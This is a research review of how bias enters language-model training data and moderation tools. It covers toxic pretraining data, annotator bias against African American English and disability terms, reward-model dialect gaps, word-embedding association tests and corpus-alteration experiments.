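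Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this overlooks post-training. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the same amount of C4 text, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They then tried to make each version less toxic. One method, steering, finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with toxic text and shifts the activity away from it as the model writes. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

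The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). Lower is better.

| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

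The model trained with 4chan data started out more toxic than the model without it, but ended up less toxic under every treatment shown. Li and colleagues argue that this is because a model with few toxic examples has no distinct internal representation of toxicity, so methods that suppress it also disturb other things. In support, they could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan data. Raising the share of 4chan data beyond 10% made the steered models worse again.

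The steering results are weaker than they look because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. At settings with about equal damage, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is better evidence because toxicity fell on both sets with little difference in damage.

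Li and colleagues call their answer on whether to filter toxic data "definitive", which is too strong for a study of one small model and one unusual source of abuse. They themselves say that developers should find the right amount of toxic data by experiment. Whether the extra toxic text helps also depends on who will use the model. A company that controls post-training might benefit, but anyone who downloads the model without post-training gets a more toxic version.

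The experiment also provides little evidence about word lists like C4's. Li and colleagues added abusive posts to a corpus that the word list had already filtered, and they did not test restoring the medical, legal and dialect text that the list had removed. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists at all, arguing that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and in what context, and that people can write hateful things without any listed word.

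## How annotators' judgements enter labelled data

Developers who want something better than a word list usually train a classifier on posts that people have labelled. The classifier learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements, including any bias in them.

### How a post gets its label

People building a toxicity dataset first have to find toxic posts. Abuse is rare, at 0.1% to 3% of tweets by one estimate, so many search for posts containing listed slurs instead of sampling at random. They then write guidelines and pay annotators, often crowd workers recruited online, to apply them to the posts. Several people usually judge each post, and the majority's answer becomes the label.

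Bias can enter at every step of building a dataset. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, explain that one dataset contains too much African American English because some search terms were common in that dialect. They also mention a dataset for which 48% of the annotators lived in Venezuela. Its makers did not consider whether this affected the labels, or whether the annotators knew English well enough.

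Annotation guidelines can differ from the definition users see. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotation scheme counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A majority vote can also discard the judgement of the only annotator who understood a post.

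### Harmless comments that mention an identity

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early classifiers trained on these comments wrongly gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test sample were toxic. If that share holds for the whole dataset, roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of abuse would have been right more often than not on this data, but it would have badly misjudged ordinary conversation that used the word.

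The annotators could have labelled every comment correctly and the problem would still exist. This is an association bias in what people wrote, so hiring better annotators would not remove it. Dixon and colleagues instead added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly. They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, adding up how far the false positive rate for each identity term differed from the overall rate:

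Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A false positive is a harmless sentence that the classifier marks as toxic. FPR is the false positive rate for all terms together, and FPRₜ is the rate for term t. The total disparity fell from 74.1 to 52.9, whereas adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The method was useful and took little effort, but most of the disparity remained.

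### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the 2016 model that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. In both collections, annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as "offensive" or "abusive" if it resembled African American English (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it gave those labels to tweets annotators had put in another category.

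| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94% of tweets in African American English and 88% of those in White-aligned English, probably because the annotators had already marked so many of the African American English tweets as offensive.

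Deas and colleagues showed that the dialect model is unreliable on web pages, so a test that does not depend on guessing anyone's dialect matters. Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The average predicted probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. That ratio of 1.5 is smaller than the 2.1 they found when they compared dialects.

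Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and applied them to ordinary tweets, again grouped with the 2016 dialect model. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers put significantly more of the "black-aligned" tweets into a negative category. The gaps were widest for the classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson had helped to build. It labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones. Even a classifier trained on labels from expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, labelled 2.3% of black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones.

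Because the two groups of tweets might contain different amounts of offensive language, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same potentially offensive word. Most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. One large gap remained for a sexist insult that people also use casually: the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets containing it as hate speech, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so it is unclear from the study how much of the remaining difference is error.

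### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on the annotators. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each under three conditions, using different workers for each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group had to consider the author's likely race directly. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

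| What annotators were told | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the "could offend someone" answers, but only information about race significantly reduced "offends me". The text was the same throughout, so the labels depended on what the annotators knew about its author. The lower figures may not be the correct ones, because some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Since 75% of the workers were white, the experiment also provides little evidence of how speakers of the dialect would judge the tweets.

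Annotators' labels also vary with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their questionnaire answers. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people whose answers showed more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these people's ratings better than other people's.

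### From error rates to removed posts

Suppose a website receives 100,000 harmless posts, of which 10,000 are in African American English and 90,000 in White-aligned English. It removes everything that Sap and colleagues' first classifier marks as offensive. The number of wrongly removed posts is the number of harmless posts multiplied by the false positive rate:

- African American English: 10,000 × 0.463 = 4,630
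- White-aligned English: 90,000 × 0.090 = 8,100

Writers of African American English produced 10% of the harmless posts but 36% of those wrongly removed. At the other group's error rate they would have lost 900 posts, so the gap in error rates caused a further 3,730 wrongful removals.

A real website would probably have lower false positive rates, because the test tweets came from a search for slurs and were harder to judge than everyday posts. Some of the "false positives" were also tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, a separate category, and few people would object to removing those. But the true error could also be higher than measured, because if annotators wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. With the second classifier's rates, the website would remove fewer harmless posts (2,600 and 4,050), but the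 share in African American English would be slightly higher, at 39%.

### Who bears the cost of moderation errors

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. Sap and colleagues found that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive equivalent in African American English, a score of 95%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, in which Perspective rated many prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists.

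Moderation tools can also fail to protect the same groups. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All five missed hate speech that used coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged replies that argued against hate speech, and slurs that members of a group used about themselves. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. An earlier test of Perspective, Jigsaw's service, by Röttger and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged too much content about particular groups, but found no systematic bias against any of them. That test did not cover dialects or coded hate speech.

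Disability terms cause similar errors. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. These short sentences exaggerate the usual effect. When the team replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with a recommended phrase for a disabled person, the average score rose by only 0.007, though it rose more for some disabilities. The average rose by 0.057 when they used phrases that guidelines advise against.

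The likely source is again a lopsided dataset. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced a Jigsaw collection of nearly two million comments. Hutchinson and colleagues found that annotators had marked 21% of its comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often.

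In *Automated Ableism*, Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) inserted different terms into real social media posts to test four sentiment tools, which rate text as positive or negative, and two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity model. The original Toxic-BERT gave an average toxicity score of 0.48 with terms such as "deaf" and "blind" and 0.08 with terms such as "non-disabled". The gap was smaller in a version trained on Jigsaw's later data, which gave average scores of 0.25 and 0.06.

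They report significant bias in all six tools, but their evidence on Google's commercial sentiment service is weak. In simple test sentences, clinical disability terms lowered the service's score by 0.04, while everyday adjectives such as "good" and "big" lowered it by 0.05. They also attribute the bias to training, which cannot explain the results for VADER. That tool uses a word list and hand-written rules, so its bias must come from those.

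How such scores affect people depends on how a website uses them. Dixon and colleagues point out that automatically removing high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay people's lives, but that a site which reviews those comments first might publish them sooner. Hutchinson and colleagues add that a prompt asking writers to reconsider a "toxic" comment could insult people who are describing their own disability. These scenarios are plausible, but neither paper tracked what happened to real posts.

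### Which tools remain in use

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new users in February. Google Cloud still offers the sentiment service on its *Natural Language AI* page. Some operators on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, are replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models.

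Perspective's labels will remain influential after its closure. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) identify Detoxify, the software that includes Toxic-BERT, as the most used open alternative. Its makers trained it on Jigsaw's data and warn that it treats profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone. Developers have also used Perspective to filter pre-training text and then to grade language models. Because the same tool does both, its grades are unlikely to reveal its filtering errors.

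OpenAI's free moderation service is another option, though the company can change the model without changing its name. Newer models such as Llama Guard let the operator define harmful content in a prompt. This makes the definition easier to adapt, but a careless operator can still write a biased one. The error rates from 2019 do not apply to these newer tools, which need separate tests.

### When annotators write the text

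For some datasets, workers write the examples as well. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) tests whether software can identify what follows from a sentence. Workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model receives the caption and one of these sentences and has to classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

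In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of a similar dataset, MultiNLI, when it should have done no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. Workers had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to make a sentence false, and the classifier had learned them. These shortcuts need not disadvantage any social group, but they allow a model to score well without doing the task.

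Workers' habits can also include stereotypes. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, used pointwise mutual information to identify the words that workers associated with captions about different groups, and found stereotypes of gender, race and age among them. A worker who has to invent something that might be true of a woman in a photo can easily fall back on a stereotype. Checking the labels would not reveal this, because "might be true" is the correct label for many stereotypes. However, some of the associations may come from the captions, and the study did not test whether models trained on SNLI repeat them.

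### Whose preferences train reward models

Preference data brings the same problem into chatbot training. Developers often use it to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) say in *Rejected Dialects* that outsiders know little about who made the judgements in most preference datasets.

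Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, their term for African American English, and checked how often each model still gave the better answer a higher score. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a number.

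All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals, and most of these differences were large. This may be partly because the translation software produced awkward writing. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated text from one of its components only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models significantly favoured White Mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models are not designed to score.

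The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general bias against African American Language. Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss arises partly because preference datasets contain little of the dialect, but they did not test this by retraining a model. In some test pairs, an answer counts as "better" only because a stronger model wrote it, not because a person chose it.

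The reward models also favoured replies in White Mainstream English when the user wrote in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English. Developers would need to ask these speakers what they want before trying to correct the models' preference.

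### Is disagreement noise or information?

Annotators often disagree about what is offensive. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.48.

Dataset builders usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise and take the majority's answer. This works well for careless mistakes. If each annotator has a 30% chance of clicking the wrong button, a majority of five will be wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2% of the time. A single answer also suits moderation systems, which have to make one decision about each post.

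Hartmann and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between annotators is information about a contested concept. They want scores to reflect how much people agree, and dataset makers to record differences between groups of annotators instead of averaging them out.

An invented example shows why majority voting can fail. Suppose a post uses a dialect that 20% of the annotators speak. Those annotators all recognise it as harmless, but 70% of the others find it offensive. Each randomly chosen annotator then has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of calling it offensive. A majority of five annotators will call it offensive about 61% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 73% of the time. Hiring more people from the same pool makes the wrong label more likely, because the disagreement reflects who the annotators are.

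Even if a dataset keeps every judgement, somebody still has to decide which ones to follow for a given use. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators who held racist beliefs also disagreed systematically with others, and few developers would want a moderation system to give their views equal weight. Publishing details about annotators can also threaten their privacy.

When annotators disagree, both sides are sometimes right. Dataset makers can often identify these cases by checking whether the same groups of annotators keep disagreeing in the same way. This check requires the individual answers, which nobody can recover from a majority label. Dataset makers therefore have a strong reason to keep those answers even for a product that will use only the average, since they can still compute a majority later.

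## How models learn associations from text

During pre-training, a model can learn skewed associations between groups and jobs, traits or sentiments in the same way it learns grammar and facts. These associations don't come from annotators' decisions, because pre-training text has no labels.

### Why prediction reproduces a skew

Suppose a corpus contains many passages that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the rest. For each passage, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the word that actually follows. Most of these adjustments favour "she", and they balance out when the model gives "she" a probability of 80%.

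The reason lies in the penalty that training tries to reduce. If q is the share of passages that continue with "she", and p is the probability that the model gives to "she", the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The model's average penalty is lowest when p, the probability it assigns to one of the two pronouns, equals q, that pronoun's share in the corpus. With q at 0.8 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that treats the two pronouns as equally likely and 0.50 for one that has learned the skew. Because the neutral model predicts this corpus less well, training moves it away from neutrality.

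The formula doesn't distinguish stereotypes from knowledge. The same kind of adjustment teaches a model to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and "she" after "The nurse said that". Models also share parameters between similar contexts, so passages about nurses can affect what a model writes about midwives, even in a sentence that isn't in the corpus. Consistent with this, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, from early in pre-training, models' stereotyped preferences correlate with word co-occurrence in their own corpora.

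### A worked example of pointwise mutual information

The formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI), the co-occurrence statistic introduced earlier, is:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. In an invented corpus of one million sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. If the words were unrelated, "nurse" and "she" would appear together in 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100 sentences. In this corpus they appear together in 300, and "nurse" and "he" appear together in 200.

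| Pair | Sentences expected by chance | Sentences observed | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "she" | 100 | 300 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| "nurse" and "he" | 200 | 200 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

In sentences about nurses, "she" appears three times as often as chance predicts, while "he" appears exactly as often as predicted. The raw counts, 300 for "she" and 200 for "he", make the difference look smaller because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the whole corpus.

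Rearranging the formula shows how PMI relates to prediction:

log p(she | nurse) = log p(she) + PMI(she, nurse)

The probability of "she" in a sentence about a nurse therefore depends on both how common "she" is overall and how strongly the corpus links it with "nurse". In the example, this gives 10% × 3 = 30%. These two factors can also offset each other. If "librarian" appears in 1,000 sentences, 200 of them with "she" and 200 with "he", a model would learn to predict the two pronouns equally often. The corpus would still associate librarians with women (a PMI of 1 for "she" and 0 for "he"), but the predictions would not show it because "she" is less common than "he" overall.

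Another weakness of counting neighbouring words is that writers tend to mention gender only when it is unexpected. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "male nurse", which is several times more common than "female nurse". Such counts would make "nurse" look more masculine than "quarterback".

### The same associations in word embeddings

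Word embeddings partly avoid this problem because they represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears. "Nurse" can end up close to "woman" if the two words appear in similar contexts, even if they seldom appear together. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

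Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a popular embedding computed from Google News articles, which represents each word as 300 numbers. Earlier work had found that subtracting one word's numbers from another's often captures a relationship between the words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic produced "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?"

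The team also ranked occupations by how closely they were associated with "she" or "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. Some links were indirect. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of that link to the female associations of both words. Many writers of the Google News text were professional journalists, but editing had not kept these associations out.

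*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced a test of how strong a pattern is and whether it could arise by chance, neither of which striking analogies can establish. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Instead of reaction times, the adapted test uses cosine similarities between word vectors.

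To test whether an embedding links men with careers and women with families, a researcher chooses male names (X), female names (Y), career words (A) and family words (B). Each name w gets an association score, which is its average closeness to the career words minus its average closeness to the family words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size, d, compares the two sets of names:

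d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the names

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher pools the names, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often a split produces a larger difference than the original grouping.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a ready-made embedding computed from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. The embedding reproduced all eight psychological findings they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), as were European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81), and male terms were closer to mathematics and female terms to the arts (1.06). The team had to drop some of the African American names in the original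 psychology test because they were too rare in the corpus.

The test is good evidence that an association exists, but poor evidence of how much it matters. It is misleading to call its effect sizes enormous by the standards of psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their "subjects" are words, not people. The formula also divides by the spread of the scores, so d can't exceed 2, and it would stay the same if every association were ten times weaker. A high value means that the scores for the two sets of names overlap little, even if the gap between them is small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

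Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embedding with US labour statistics for 50 occupations. An occupation's closeness to female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women in 2015. The embedding therefore reflects actual employment fairly accurately, though it would look heavily biased if compared with an equal split of men and women in each occupation.

The two teams drew different lessons from similar results. Bolukbasi and colleagues adjusted the embedding so that words such as "nurse" were equally close to "he" and "she", while "queen" stayed female. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about the second study, Narayanan objects that bias is part of meaning, so removing it necessarily makes a model represent language less accurately. He would leave the representation alone and control how a system acts on it. The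 researcher Hal Daumé III replied that being female is not part of the meaning of "nurse", and Bryson conceded that equating all bias with meaning may go too far. Daumé's argument is stronger, and Bolukbasi and colleagues report that their adjusted embedding still did well on standard tests. But Narayanan's proposal may be more practical, since an association can survive in indirect links like the one between receptionists and softball.

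Another commenter, Harald Korneliussen, pointed out that an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in an embedding, because the article would use the words together. Embeddings reflect what writers mention, whether or not the writers endorse it. Later language models process whole sentences and have a better chance of learning to distinguish mention from endorsement, but they too start from which words occur in which contexts.

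Later models also have no fixed list of numbers for each word that researchers can compare. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) examined a small model they had trained only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into simpler units, then checked which units responded to 665 short prompts about 11 themes, such as marriage, class and duty. Only 4 units in the first of the model's eight layers responded selectively to a theme, compared with 147 in the seventh. Gender and kinship were the most prominent themes. This suggests that a corpus's recurring themes become part of a model's internal structure. However, most of the units detected themes imprecisely, and a model trained on other novels might well have similar units, since most fiction is about men, women and families.

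### One bias from corpus to chatbot

Thaler and colleagues traced the link between gender and occupation through every stage of the OLMo model's training. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had published both the model and its training corpus, Dolma.

For each of 220 occupations, researchers took 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted male and female terms in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then gave 23 prompts about each occupation, such as the opening "On a typical day, the [occupation]", to three versions of OLMo and collected more than three million responses. The base model had only been pre-trained. The second had also learned from example answers (supervised tuning), and the third had gone through both stages and then learned from preference data.

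Their skew score is the total variation distance from an equal split, averaged over occupations, so a score of 0.25 means that the average occupation is 25 percentage points from equality. They also scored groups of related occupations:

| Occupations | Dolma corpus | Base model | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
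| Computer and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Of the 28 occupations that leaned female in the corpus, homemaker leaned most strongly, at 85%. The base model's output closely matched the corpus but mentioned women even less.

The corpus underrepresents women in most occupations, while the final model, after preference tuning, overrepresents them in most. The overall score is 0.25 for both and doesn't show this change, because 25% and 75% are equally far from 50%. A researcher who wants to know the effect of training should report women's share itself, or at least whether it rose or fell.

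Thaler and colleagues explain that fields traditionally associated with women score low in Dolma because women are underrepresented throughout the corpus, which brings these fields close to an even split. The librarian example above works the same way. Healthcare support's score near zero therefore does not mean that the corpus is free of the stereotype linking this work to women. When tuning made women more common in the model's responses generally, healthcare support moved far from an even split, while occupations that men traditionally hold still had relatively few female mentions.

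Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the skew in its data, from 0.25 to 0.35. Part of that increase may come from how they counted. They counted gendered terms in individual sentences of the corpus, but discarded any model response that mentioned both genders. Suppose a model writes about two people per response and makes each of them male 75% of the time, as in its corpus. Both people will be men in 56% of responses and women in 6%. After the mixed responses are discarded, 90% of the remaining responses are about men, so the score rises from 0.25 to 0.40 without any amplification. The study is much better evidence that the base model shares the corpus's skew than that it amplifies it.

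Some of the change between the base model and the tuned versions may come from the prompts, because the researchers had to give the base model unfinished statements and the tuned versions questions. The wording of the prompts made little difference within each version, which is somewhat reassuring.

The tuning data offer a partial explanation for the change, since the example answers were more balanced than Dolma, with 61% male terms and 39% female. But word frequencies alone can't explain why the final model favours women, because every training dataset, including the preference data, contains more male terms than female ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers in the preference data were more male-dominated than the accepted ones, so training pushed the model away from male-dominated answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data.

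### Why a matching pattern does not prove the source

Dodge and colleagues found another match between a corpus and a model when they audited C4. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that compared people of two ethnicities without enough information to answer. For example, they told the model that an Arab woman was taking classes with a Jewish woman, and asked who was a bad driver. The model's answers associated "Jewish" with the positive side 67.1% of the time, the highest of the 15 ethnicities, and "Arab" 37.0% of the time, almost the lowest.

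The researchers then counted positive and negative words in every C4 paragraph that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". In paragraphs with "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". The model's bias is in the same direction, which is consistent with the model having learned it from C4.

This is not proof, for several reasons. Dodge and colleagues chose these two ethnicities because the model's answers about them were so far apart, and a corpus has an even chance of leaning the same way as the model on any one pair. The gap also depends heavily on which list of positive and negative words they used. It was 7.5 percentage points with the list they considered most robust, but only 2.0 and 1.4 points with two others. Finally, the counts don't show what the positive and negative words describe. A report on a war in an Arab country would contain many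 negative words even if it was sympathetic to its people.

UnifiedQA also learned from other data, including eight question-answering datasets, and any of these could have contributed. Even if pre-training was responsible, a different web corpus might have had the same effect. Within C4, the gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, although these samples were small.

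The questions forced the model to choose one person, so a slight bias could decide the answer nearly every time. The model's 30-point gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence of another source, even though it is much wider than any gap in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues say only that C4 *could* be the source. Testing this would require changing the text and retraining the model with everything else kept the same.

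### What happens when researchers change the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pre-training of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, to test whether ordinary partisan text has an effect.

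The researchers measured the models' politics with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text generally moved them right. Most shifts were small. The largest the paper highlights was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Critics call the questionnaire's statements vague and its scoring unclear, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

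The more useful part of the experiment is what happened downstream. The team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on identical labelled data to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall performance changed little on hate speech. On misinformation, balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text. The researchers also broke down the hate speech scores by the group under attack:

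| Extra pre-training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate speech against dominant groups. The results for both minorities in the table support the first claim. The evidence for the second is less consistent, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored worst on hate speech against men. Most of the differences are only one or two points. When detecting misinformation, models were stricter towards outlets whose politics opposed those of their training text.

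The starting model and the labelled data were the same throughout, so any difference beyond random variation between training runs must have come from the extra text. It is harder to say which property of the text was responsible, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums differ in their topics, vocabulary and users as well as their opinions. A model might detect some insults better only because it had seen more discussion of the people they target.

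In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made a much narrower change, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training text. Pythia is a family of models released with their training data, the exact order in which each model processed it, and copies of the models saved during training. The researchers could therefore return to a late stage of training and rerun the rest on the altered text. They altered the last 7% of the text for four models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and also tried the last 21% for one model.

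They then tested the models on WinoBias and a corrected version of CrowS-Pairs. On WinoBias, every altered model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than its unaltered counterpart, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, though the scores were noisy. The change did little damage to the models' general ability to predict text.

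This is strong evidence that pronouns in the corpus affect a model's gender bias, since almost nothing else differed. But the researchers replaced "he" with "she" everywhere, for nurses as well as engineers, which made "she" far more common overall rather than balancing the corpus. A model could become less stereotyped about engineers just by writing "she" more often about everyone.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained from the start on a corpus in which every sentence with a gendered term also appeared with the genders swapped. This made the corpus about 59% larger, so the researchers trained comparison models on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The swapped sentences prevented the steady growth in bias seen in ordinary training, while random duplication reduced bias only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from balancing the genders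 rather than adding text.

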